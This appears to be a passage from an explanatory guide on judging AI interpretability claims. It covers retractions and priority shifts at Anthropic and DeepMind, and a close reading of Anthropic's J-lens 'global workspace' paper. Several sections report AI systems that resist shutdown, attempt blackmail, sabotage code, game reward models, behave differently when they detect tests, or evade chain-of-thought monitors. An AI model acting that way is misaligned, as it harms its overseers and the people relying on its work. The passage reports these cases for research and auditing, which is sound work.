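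The incident also suggests a good test of whether internal readings are useful. Anthropic found that its new offline monitors, which read the chain of thought, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to classify the situation as one with nothing real at stake. A simpler method therefore fails on this task, and nobody chose the task to make interpretability look good. If an NLA or a probe could flag such cases, and the company also reported how many harmless transcripts the tool flagged, that would be evidence of a safety benefit.

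## Finding what a company later corrected, softened or dropped

A company may stop believing a claim, or stop working towards it, while other people keep quoting it. A reader who finds the claim a year later needs to know whether the researchers still stand by it and, if not, what changed. The phrase "walking it back", which critics often use for any change, covers five outcomes with very different implications for the original claim.

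| What happened | What it implies about the earlier claim | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Formal retraction | The authors or publisher have withdrawn the work, so nobody should rely on it | The journal's page for the paper, or a withdrawal notice on a preprint server |
| Correction of an error | One statement or number was wrong, and the rest may stand | Version histories, notes on the page, later posts about the same events |
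| Narrower restatement | The researchers now claim less, perhaps without mentioning the old wording | Introductions and limitations sections of later papers |
| Silent abandonment | Very little, since researchers drop true claims as well as false ones | Archived web pages, promised follow-ups that never appeared |
| Announced change of priorities | The team is working on something else, and its old results may all be sound | Team updates, talks and forum posts |

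### Retractions, corrections and restatements

When a journal retracts a paper, an editor attaches a notice and databases pass it on. A company that publishes on its own website has no outside editor to do this. It can add a note, reword a sentence or delete the page. Readers should expect to find no retraction notice on a company's paper whether or not the paper is sound, so the absence of one is almost no evidence of soundness. It isn't evidence of concealment either, since few overclaims would lead to a retraction even at a journal. Editors withdraw papers whose findings they no longer trust, and they can trust the findings of a good experiment even if the paper describes them too confidently.

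Readers can compare the dated versions of a paper on a preprint server. For a company's web page, they may have to rely on the Internet Archive, which stores old copies of websites. These copies can preserve a company's stated aims as well as its results. For example, Anthropic wrote on the *Transformer Circuits* home page in December 2025 that nobody really knows how language models work internally and that its interpretability team "strives to change that".

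Anthropic keeps a fuller record of some of its safety goals. When it completes or substantially changes a goal, it moves the old wording to a public archive, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. One entry preserves a February 2026 goal to build an internal method that matches the combined participants in the company's bug bounty at finding jailbreaks. The entry shows the original deadline, January 2027, and the date in October 2026 when Anthropic considered the goal complete.

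Corrections often appear in a later post about the same events. Anthropic's July 2026 account of the Claude break-ins covered three incidents, which the company had found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, explained that the scan had missed a set of transcripts, and it added a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. In the same post, it withdrew the July account's strong claims about what Claude Mythos 5 had believed.

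Narrower restatements are harder to spot because researchers may present them as new work. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) introduce an improved version of the "J-lens", a technique from Anthropic's workspace paper for reading out concepts in a model's middle layers. They explain that the original averages over many positions in a text, some of which are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Anyone who relies on the original paper would want to know this, but it appears in one of the team's short, informal updates.

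A restatement can also weaken a premise behind a line of research. Researchers turned to SAEs partly because single neurons respond to unrelated things. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), work done as part of an Anthropic fellowship, looks instead at what each neuron adds to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the same word, "John", in two unrelated settings: text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and text about the Gospel writer. In the cases sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts *at once* only about 1 per cent of the time or less. Single neurons still respond to unrelated things, but that is now a weaker reason to think they are too tangled to study.

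### Amodei's goal for 2027

Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) contains a company goal and a personal forecast that are easy to confuse. Anthropic's goal was to reach "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei himself would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, a kind of MRI scan. His forecast has until 2035 to come true, so it is too early to call it a failed prediction.

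The goal is hard to score because Amodei did not list the problems, define "reliably" or set a limit on false alarms. "By 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends, so on 5 December 2026 the deadline was either less than four weeks or almost thirteen months away. His longer-term aspiration, which gives a better idea of what success would involve, was a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks. He thought such scans would probably become a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models.

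By December 2026 interpretability had helped find some real problems. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used NLAs, which turn activations into English, to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The NLAs helped them diagnose safety-relevant behaviour and revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't write that in its output. The researchers supported these findings with other methods. But readers can't work out from a few successes in audits what share of a model's problems the tools find, and the goal depends on that share.

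Other evidence from 2026 suggests the goal was still some way off. Anthropic found all four cybersecurity incidents by searching transcripts, and it didn't find the earliest, from January, until August. Transcripts are the obvious place to look for signs of internet access, so this is weak evidence against interpretability, but it shows that the company still relied on text to find out what its models had done.

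In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on that report. Still, a company that could reliably detect most problems in its models could probably have made a stronger case.

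### DeepMind's change of strategy

On 1 December 2025, eight researchers at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that their team had changed direction. They describe their old aim as "complete reverse-engineering of neural networks" and their new one as "pragmatic interpretability", which means working directly on problems that matter for making artificial general intelligence go well. They had just moved away from the old aim when they described it, so they may have made it sound more ambitious than it was.

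Part of the team's reasoning was that newer models gave researchers real problems to practise on, since they showed hints of scheming and behaved differently when they recognised a test. The team was also disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, "from both us and others", and thought that near-complete reverse-engineering was still far out of reach. One obstacle is self-repair, in which other parts of the network may make up for a component that researchers remove, so the experiment doesn't cleanly show what the component did. Another is that SAEs still rebuild activations with a significant error, and the team saw no sign that this error would go away.

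The researchers are unusually specific about their own mistakes. They spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged their progress by how accurately an SAE rebuilt activations with a given number of active features. They found designs that improved this score but couldn't say what a better score meant for users. They now think they made "significant tactical errors" and would have learned faster by testing SAEs on practical tasks, as they later did with harmful prompts. They still saw some use for SAEs but cut back because the technique didn't seem useful enough to justify so much of the field's effort.

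DeepMind's team now measures its progress with "proxy tasks", which are objective tests that stand in for a goal nobody can study directly. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved 0 per cent of the time in alignment tests before release because it had become better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for this awareness from the activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. DeepMind's team warns that side effects of such interventions are hard to rule out. Still, the result is good evidence of progress towards Amodei's goal, because changing the activations exposed a problem that the usual tests had missed, even though the researchers understood very little of what the model was doing.

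The team also used to think that methods that look inside a model were inherently more rigorous than methods that study its outputs, but it now writes, "We no longer believe this." It had investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's chain of thought, which suggested that the model was confused about whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown came first. When the team clarified this in the prompt, the model always complied, and the team stopped there without looking at its activations.

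A headline such as "DeepMind gives up on understanding AI" would be an overclaim too. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team argues that an additional researcher will probably do more good by working on practical tasks, but it accepts that reverse-engineering might work with more time and investment, and does not ask others to stop.

### Anthropic's new priorities

A year later, Anthropic's team announced a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had previously focused mainly on a long-term agenda "aimed at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models". Over the past year, he writes, its priorities have "shifted substantially" towards research likely to help with safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team has also adopted new ways of describing a model's cognition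 at different levels of detail.

Lindsey first explains why the work is needed. Companies look for misbehaviour partly by reading what a model writes, and he worries that this will work less well as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Incidents such as the break-ins have also created demand for investigations, which often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

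A change of priorities is not in itself a retraction. The evidence for the Dallas circuit was as good on 4 December as on 2 December. The change also doesn't obviously conflict with Amodei's goal of building tools that detect problems, since the team is now putting more effort into detection. It does affect how the team expects to reach that goal. Amodei described progress largely as finding more features and circuits, and thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts. The new work is meant to be useful long before anyone has a complete inventory.

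Lindsey's phrase "over the past year" also means that the change began well before he announced it. Until then, outsiders could easily have missed it or mistaken it for silent abandonment, though other teams' work contained clues. In December 2025, DeepMind's researchers had already praised Lindsey's team for pragmatic work and described how it investigates a puzzling behaviour with whatever tools help.

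### Inflated claims or revised aims

When a company promises to understand its models and later chooses an easier target, a cynical reader may conclude that it enjoyed the credit and then moved on, while a more charitable reader may conclude that its researchers tried something hard, learned from the attempt and told people. Readers can partly test these explanations by checking whether the evidence against the original aim already existed when the company announced it.

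Amodei wrote in his essay that recent progress, especially on circuits, made him feel "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". A month earlier, the researchers who traced those circuits had published their doubts about relying on the method for safety, so "on the verge" was stronger than the evidence supported.

The rest of the essay is harder to fault. Amodei called the task "Herculean" and acknowledged a gap between abstract theory and practical value. He also advised governments not to require companies to run "AI MRI" tests yet, because it wasn't clear what such a law should require. Someone trying to present interpretability as finished probably wouldn't write that. But he did use its prospects to argue for policy, writing that limits on chip exports to China could give interpretability more time to mature. Governments therefore had a practical reason to want his timetable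 to be right.

DeepMind's case fits the kinder reading much better. The researchers cite their own experiments, including one that contradicted their prediction, and explain what would have corrected them sooner. In the discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one sceptic, who had left interpretability out of a research agenda years earlier, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". Another participant thought the mistake was the new policy itself, because important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and Newton and Darwin could hardly have explained in advance how their theories would change the world. If that is right, the disappointing results from SAEs were a reason to try another route to full understanding rather than aim for less.

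The first reasons Lindsey gives depend on models and incidents from 2026, so Anthropic could not have cited them in April 2025. This supports the view that the team responded to events. It doesn't settle whether full understanding was ever a realistic aim, since a team may put urgent work ahead of a goal it still thinks it can reach.

### Whether the revisions reached the same readers

Amodei addressed his essay to companies, governments and society as well as researchers, but the revisions mostly appeared in places that specialists read. DeepMind's team posted its announcement on LessWrong, where it received 151 points and 41 comments. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explained it to another specialist audience a day later. The sceptic who had found the outcome foreseeable thanked Nanda because "Most people pivot quietly". The praise is fair, but people who had learned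 about interpretability from the news were unlikely to see either version. Lindsey's update appeared on the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, and the English-language press did not seem to have covered it two days later, though that is a short time and a team's research plans rarely make news.

Another revision went viral in October 2026. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's 2023 work on explaining neurons, argues that he and much of the field misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily. Much of that evidence came from an old image model in which almost none of the last layer's neurons made sense. He attributes this to flaws in the model's design and to weak tools. With a better design but the same model size and training data, he finds that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in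 that layer are easy to interpret.

The essay reached Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that he was particularly interested in Cammarata's work while OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire or forming a partnership with it. Unlike the other revisions, the essay replaced a discouraging claim with an exciting one, which probably helped it spread.

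The claim may also be too strong. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) examined a result from a technical paper that Goodfire released after the essay. The Goodfire researchers had kept only the strongest 7.8 per cent of neurons in the relevant parts of one model on each token, and the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9 per cent. inneratom-ai allowed the same rise in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each one needed. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent to 21.5 per cent as the models grew, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. This makes it harder to claim that large models rely mostly on a few neurons, although it doesn't test Cammarata's other claim, that most neurons have one main job. The post had a score of 1 and no comments in its first week.

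## A worked reading of Anthropic's 2026 global workspace release

On 6 July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude has "a privileged mental workspace", which emerged in training without anyone designing it and holds thoughts that Claude doesn't write down. Anthropic released a companion post, a video, messages on X and a very long paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026). The release is good to practise on because it contains some careless sentences even though most of its experiments are careful.

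Global workspace theory is an attempt to explain why people are aware of so little of what their brains do. In the version that Bernard Baars published in 1988, specialist systems for tasks such as vision and language work in parallel, outside awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that all these systems can read. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later proposed how neurons might implement this workspace.

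In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the set of outside responses that Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind divides the release into four claims:

1. Scientific: the model keeps some intermediate steps of its reasoning in a common internal space.
2. Methodological: a new technique, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, finds this space, and does so better than an older technique.
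3. Practical: the J-lens is useful, for example in safety audits.
4. Philosophical: the space is analogous to a global workspace.

A reader can accept the scientific claim and reject the philosophical one, so each needs its own evidence.

### How the J-lens works

The J-lens turns a token's activations at a given layer, h, into a list of words. Gurnee and colleagues first compute how small changes to h would change the final layer. The result is a grid of numbers called a Jacobian, which gives the effect of each number in h on each number in the final layer. They compute these effects for the same token and every later one, because a concept may influence what the model says much later.

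A Jacobian from one prompt mixes a concept's usual effect with its effect in that particular sentence. To isolate the usual effect, the researchers average over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final layer, position t′) ÷ ∂h(this layer, position t), for t′ at or after t

Each layer has its own J. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J and then apply the model's own last step, which converts final-layer activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

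lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here norm rescales the numbers, W holds one row of weights per token, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The top tokens are the ones that h would, on average, make the model more likely to output now or later. An older technique, the logit lens, leaves out J, so it treats a middle layer as though it used the same coordinates as the last layer.

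The method also gives each token a direction, v, at each layer, which lets the researchers exchange two concepts. They measure how much of h lies along each direction (c₁ for "spider" and c₂ for "ant", say) and swap the amounts:

h′ = h + (c₁ − c₂)(v₂ − v₁)

The rest of h stays the same.

The researchers chose these directions for their effect on what the model says. In one experiment, Claude silently picked a sport, the researchers replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby", and Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. Anthropic's post presents this as proof that Claude reads its answer out of the workspace, but it would have been surprising if the swap had failed. The more informative experiments test effects that the method does not build in.

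### What the J-space is

The model's vocabulary has more tokens than h has numbers, so combining enough J-lens directions could produce almost any activation. The researchers therefore restrict the J-space to activations formed by adding a small number of these directions, usually at most 25, in non-negative amounts. Any real activation then splits into the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer on Hugging Face, warns that despite the name it is not "a hidden room somewhere inside the network".

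The researchers got the number 25 by adding J-lens directions until the next one improved the match no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this typically happened at about 25 directions. Together, these explained at most 10 per cent of the variation in the activations beyond what random directions explained.

In the post, Anthropic writes that the J-space accounts for "less than a tenth of the overall activity" in Claude's processing. The number is right, but it is a share of variation, which, as the explainer points out, is different from a share of the model's dimensions or of its information. Many readers will mistakenly take it to mean that less than a tenth of Claude's work involves the J-space.

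Anthropic also writes that the J-space holds "a few dozen concepts" at a time. The paper contains a similar phrase, but Gurnee and colleagues caution that 25 directions need not be 25 concepts, since several can describe one idea. A few dozen is accurate as a count of words, but the number of separate ideas is much smaller. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at any point, and one or two at any single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly all 80 were present after the model had read the first few, including animals it had not yet reached, apparently because it was representing the category.

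### Does Claude keep intermediate steps there?

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the model to work out that the animal is a spider. "Spider" appears in the J-lens at the middle layers, though neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In swaps on 50 such two-step questions, the answer matching the substituted word ranked first in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

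The "spider" direction might partly encode the answer "8", in which case the swap would work without any reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network, so the model seems to use "spider" before it has computed "8".

The researchers also asked whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activations. For 90 questions, they represented the unspoken concept without using the J-lens, by averaging activations over other prompts that implied it. They then separated the J-space part of this representation, which held only about 10 to 15 per cent of its variation, from the rest.

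| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions | 60% |
| The J-space part of the separate representation | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space part held fixed | 6% |

This is probably the best evidence in the paper. The small J-space part produces most of the effect, and most of the remainder's effect also depends on the J-space.

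Anthropic's post describes how replacing "France" with "China" in a single edit changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. Anthropic argues that all four answers must draw on one shared representation, because if Claude had a separate copy for each kind of question, the edit would have changed at most one answer. The result doesn't establish this, because several copies that pointed in similar directions would all change together.

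The post also omits how often such swaps work. Gurnee and colleagues tried 192 of them, covering countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question about each. The matching answer came first in 76 cases, or 40 per cent. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101, or 53 per cent. Countries did best and number words did badly, so the post's example comes from the most favourable category. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-lens to begin with. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the J-lens may have the wrong directions for them, and the researchers can't tell which. A fair summary for the post would have been:

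> Changing one pattern can change Claude's answers to several kinds of question about a country, but it works less well for other concepts.

The workspace theory also predicts that some tasks won't need the workspace. The researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French". Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The result held across eight passages. In a similar test, swapping the length of a line of text changed the length Claude reported but not where it broke the line.

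### Taking the workspace away

Anthropic writes in the post that it "tried deleting the J-space entirely". The researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token, across a band of layers, although about 25 are typically active. They also kept the directions for any word the model was about to say. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores on sentiment, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage hardly changed.

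The post lists "recalling simple facts" among the abilities that don't involve the J-space. The paper's evidence is less clear. The edited Sonnet 4.5 could still answer multiple-choice knowledge questions, but it did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without answer options. Its translations, summaries and sonnets were also much worse than Haiku 4.5's.

Another explanation fits much of this pattern. In the tasks where performance held up, the model mostly had to choose between options or copy an answer from the text. In the tasks where performance dropped, it had to produce its own words, and removing directions tied to words might make that harder even if those directions had nothing to do with reasoning. But the model did fairly well on school mathematics problems when it could write out its steps, and much worse when it had to answer at once. This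 favours Anthropic's explanation that writing replaces some of what the J-space would otherwise hold.

### Nanda's replication

Nanda calls the evidence for a common space "overwhelming", although he isn't convinced of every detail. He had suspected such a space existed, because a model that solves (3 + 4) × 2 in one pass must store the 7 somewhere, and a consistent format would let many parts of the network use it. His main worry was that Claude might not be reasoning in steps. If "Paris" is roughly "French" plus "capital city", the model could reach it by adding the two associations in parallel. He thinks the difference in timing between the two kinds of swap makes this unlikely in Claude.

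With two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, he repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Changing what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Multilingual questions and typing errors | Replicated |
| Two-step facts | Swaps had an effect, but swapping the answer itself always worked better |
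| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda says his team replicated "the core claims", which is generous. On two-step facts, the result that persuaded him in Claude did not appear in Qwen. He thinks the questions were too easy and included pairs such as France and Paris, and that the two failures may reflect his team's mistakes or a weaker model. These explanations are plausible, but until someone tries harder questions, the evidence for multi-step reasoning in the J-space comes mainly from Claude. Anthropic's post describes the work more accurately, as a replication of "some of our findings".

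### Is the J-lens better than what came before?

Gurnee and colleagues concede that the logit lens captures "much of the workspace-like structure", though less reliably in earlier layers. According to Nanda, their tests show that a J-lens limited to the next token is only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the measured gain comes from also counting later tokens. He accepts that the J-lens is better and notes that fitting it takes little compute. Ten prompts work almost as well as 1,000, and his team fitted a version to a 397-billion-parameter model in about an hour.

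The J-lens did better than the logit lens in independent tests on smaller models. The Hugging Face explainer reports a test of a version of the spider prompt on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. "Spiders" was the J-lens's top word at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This test used a single prompt, chosen because the answer was known. *The Jacobian lens*, a tutorial with a wider set of tests on a model with 0.8 billion parameters, also found the J-lens ahead. But on poetry, the J-lens scored only 0.039 and the logit lens 0.031. A higher score means the concept is readable in more layers, so neither lens could read the concept in much of the model.

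*J-Lens*, a LessWrong post about GPT-2, reports that the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested. Too little data is an unlikely cause, because raising the number of text sequences from 30 to 150 made little difference and Nanda's team needed only a few prompts. GPT-2 may be too small to have the structure the J-lens is meant to detect, or the test may be flawed. The result is a reason to doubt that the method works on every language model, but it is weak evidence about Claude.

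The later *R-lens* keeps the J-lens's averaging but changes how the computer traces effects back through the network, so that fewer errors build up. The notes to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection of fitted lenses, explain that this doesn't alter the model's own computation. The R-lens gives clearer readings in early layers and detects some relevant concepts that the J-lens misses.

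The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey described in October 2026, includes that change. It also sorts each layer's activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights that mostly discard the clusters giving poor readings. Finally, it filters out spurious words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens reveals intermediate steps more reliably than either of the other two lenses.

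Gurnee and colleagues found almost nothing readable in the first third of the network and placed the start of the workspace at the end of that third. They admitted that the early layers might hold content in a form the J-lens can't read. The R-lens's improvements make that explanation more likely, although a readable word in an early layer may still play no part in the model's answer.

### Reading a model's silent reasoning

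Anthropic tested the J-lens on a scenario from its earlier safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive who plans to shut the model down that day is having an affair. While the model read the emails, before it wrote anything, the J-lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed 28 directions linked to the idea of a test, such as "fake" and "simulation", and ran the scenario again.

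| | Unedited | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrote that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

In the post, Anthropic writes that the edited model threatened blackmail "some of the time", and that its earlier good behaviour "may have been driven in part" by knowing about the test. The hedges are suitable, but readers can't tell that "some" means 7 per cent. The post also omits that the edited model usually still refused, and gave ethical reasons.

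Nanda considers the result confounded. Removing the direction for "fake" makes the model less likely to write "fake", and a model that hasn't written "this is a test" may then act differently, whether or not it has recognised the test. He still expects a real effect, because the unedited model never attempted blackmail even when it didn't mention a test. The trial counts offer some support for this. About 52 unedited trials contained no such mention, and if each had a 7 per cent chance of ending in blackmail, the chance of seeing none would be about 2 per cent. But the trials without a mention may have differed in other ways. Removing 28 unrelated directions would be a helpful control, but the paper's main text doesn't report one.

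Anthropic's description of another example was less accurate in the press than in the paper. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* quotes the company as describing "a model secretly trained to sabotage code", in which "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared at the start of ordinary coding answers. According to the paper, other researchers had first trained the model on invented documents about cheating in coding tasks, then on real coding tasks, where it learned to cheat. Its wider misbehaviour followed without direct training. The post's wording, that the training "led it to write subtly sabotaged code", is closer to the paper's account.

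But the post goes too far in saying that the model's "malicious goal was evident in the J-space". The suspicious words were already common after the model had read the documents, before it had practised any cheating. The documents may have changed its inclinations, but the J-lens may also have been showing what the model had recently read about. Nanda similarly points out that such specially trained models may think about their narrow subject all the time.

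Nanda was more impressed by the results from a model that other researchers had trained to please the automated judges used in its training and to hide that it was doing so. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the J-lens even when a user asked for 17 times 23. They never appeared in a comparison model, and the logit lens didn't show them. He was also impressed by a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 ignored some fabricated search results. The J-lens showed "injection" and "fraud", which suggested an explanation he had not thought of.

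He predicts that the J-lens will be moderately useful for suggesting explanations and less useful for confirming them. He expects many false positives and wouldn't be surprised if it failed to help in any given investigation. He says almost no existing interpretability technique does better. By his account, the J-lens was moderately better than SAEs in the paper's test with an automated auditor. It matched natural language autoencoders in some settings but was much worse than they were at explaining reward hacking and unexpected changes of language.

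Gurnee and colleagues agree that monitoring the J-space is not enough, since well-practised bad behaviour might bypass it. They also say they can't make sense of some readings and haven't measured how often this happens. The Spanish experiment is a further reason for caution, because "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about as often when Claude was continuing the passage, where the swap had no effect, as when it was naming the language. An auditor who sees "manipulation" in the J-lens therefore knows that the model represented the idea, but needs an intervention to find out whether the idea affected its behaviour.

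The researchers also used the theory to design a training method. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that drew on Anthropic's written principles. They then tested it without interruptions. On 27 transcripts in which an agent had faked a software bug, the model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means presenting the fake as real. Removing 176 directions for words such as "ethical" raised the score to 0.22. On 100 role-plays that encouraged deception, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing similar directions raised it only to 0.23, and raised the untrained model's score to 0.48.

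Anthropic writes in the post that the J-lens let it "see why" the training worked. That claim is fair for the faked bugs but too strong for the role-plays. Nanda liked the method but thought other theories could have inspired it equally well, so he took its success as little evidence for this theory.

### Is it a global workspace?

Gurnee and colleagues claim only a partial likeness. They say that the J-space has many of the functions of the brain's workspace but "only some of its architectural properties". Part of their case is a chart of how similar the arrangement of J-lens directions is between layers. For Sonnet 4.5 it shows three blocks, which they call sensory, workspace and motor. The post is more confident than the paper about several such findings:

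| In the post | In the paper |
|---|---|
| Claude has "a privileged mental workspace" amid "a sea of more automatic, inflexible processing" | The judgement about where the workspace ends was "somewhat post-hoc", and "the observed sharpness is exaggerated by layer subsampling" |
| Anthropic can now make "a meaningful distinction" between Claude's deliberate and automatic decisions | The researchers have "no way of predicting in advance" whether a given computation will use the J-space |
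| Claude "seems to notice when its control fails", because "damn" appears when it can't suppress a thought | The researchers haven't shown that the failure causes the word to appear, rather than the instruction to suppress the thought |

Layer subsampling means the researchers charted 25 evenly spaced layers. Leaving out the layers in between can make a gradual change look like a jump. "Post-hoc" means they looked at the data before deciding where the workspace ends, and had no principle for separating a workspace representation from one that only drives the next word.

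Dehaene and Naccache are the most enthusiastic of the commentators. They regard the paper as a landmark in consciousness research. They think Claude meets one of their two criteria for a conscious machine, which is making selected information available to the whole system, and they see early signs of the other, self-monitoring. But they also list many differences between Claude and humans. Claude has no cells dedicated to the workspace, no signals that loop back within a single pass, no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. Dehaene and Naccache helped create the theory, so they welcome a finding that supports it, and Dehaene discloses that he used Claude to help with the first draft.

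One experiment that they prompted concerned ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing way in which information enters the brain's workspace. The researchers fed Claude sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a blend of two countries:

blend = (1 − α) × country B + α × country A

As α rose from 0 to 1, activations in the early layers changed smoothly. From about 38 per cent of the way through the network, they stayed close to those for one country and then jumped to those for the other. The theory predicts this jump, but Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar sharp boundaries in the middle layers of language models. Such jumps may be common in these networks, whether or not they have a workspace.

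Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, separate three claims that the word "workspace" covers. They find strong evidence for a "privileged set", meaning that the model can report some of its representations and use them flexibly. They see signs that those representations also form a single system with shared mechanisms, which they call a "privileged stream", but are not convinced. A full workspace would also have to coordinate separate specialist modules, and Anthropic's paper provides no evidence of those. They don't object to Anthropic's term, but they caution that the J-lens picks out directions that have large effects, so finding that these directions are unusually influential is less surprising than it sounds.

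The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is much harsher in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, published on his site The Intrinsic Perspective. He argues that Anthropic has reduced the theory to reportability. He calls a theory trivial if it equates consciousness with whatever a system can report and scientists test it by collecting reports, because no result could contradict it. The J-lens measures how strongly activations dispose a model to say things, and the simpler logit lens finds much of the same structure, which he takes as confirmation of his argument. He also thinks that only the post-hoc boundary separates Anthropic's account from a provably trivial one.

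Hoel's argument is strong against anyone who treats the J-lens as a detector of consciousness. It is weaker against the scientific claim, because the experiments could have failed and some did. At normal strength, 116 of the 192 swaps didn't produce the matching answer. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" also changed the author Claude named but not the language it wrote in, and both should have changed if the J-space only measured influence on the output.

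Hoel also points to charts that someone at Prime Intellect made by running Anthropic's code on many open models. Most of the charts lack the three clean blocks. Hoel warns that the analysis isn't his or an exact replication, and that he doesn't want to rely on it too heavily. But Nanda's chart for Qwen is similar, with blurrier blocks and a middle region made of two or three overlapping bands. The three-part structure is probably not a general feature of language models, despite the paper's title, but the swaps don't depend on it.

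A commenter under Hoel's article, who identifies as an AI researcher, accepts the findings but objects to the framing. The commenter argues that any network that chains steps efficiently would keep reusable intermediate results, so calling them a global workspace adds no new predictions. Nanda likewise explains why the space exists without using global workspace theory, and he finds the philosophical claim the least interesting of the four.

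Still, the theory suggested experiments that an engineer might not have tried. One, prompted by Dehaene and Naccache, used passages that hinted at a concept, such as France, without naming it. When the researchers removed the concept's direction from the early workspace layers, Claude could still name the concept, but when told to avoid naming it, Claude failed about five times as often. This is what we would expect if deliberate restraint needs the workspace, and efficiency alone doesn't obviously predict it.

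### What the headlines said

Philosophers distinguish access consciousness (information being available for reasoning and report) from phenomenal consciousness (having experiences). The paper concerns the first and takes no position on how it relates to the second. Anthropic states near both the start and the end of the post that its experiments don't show Claude can have experiences.

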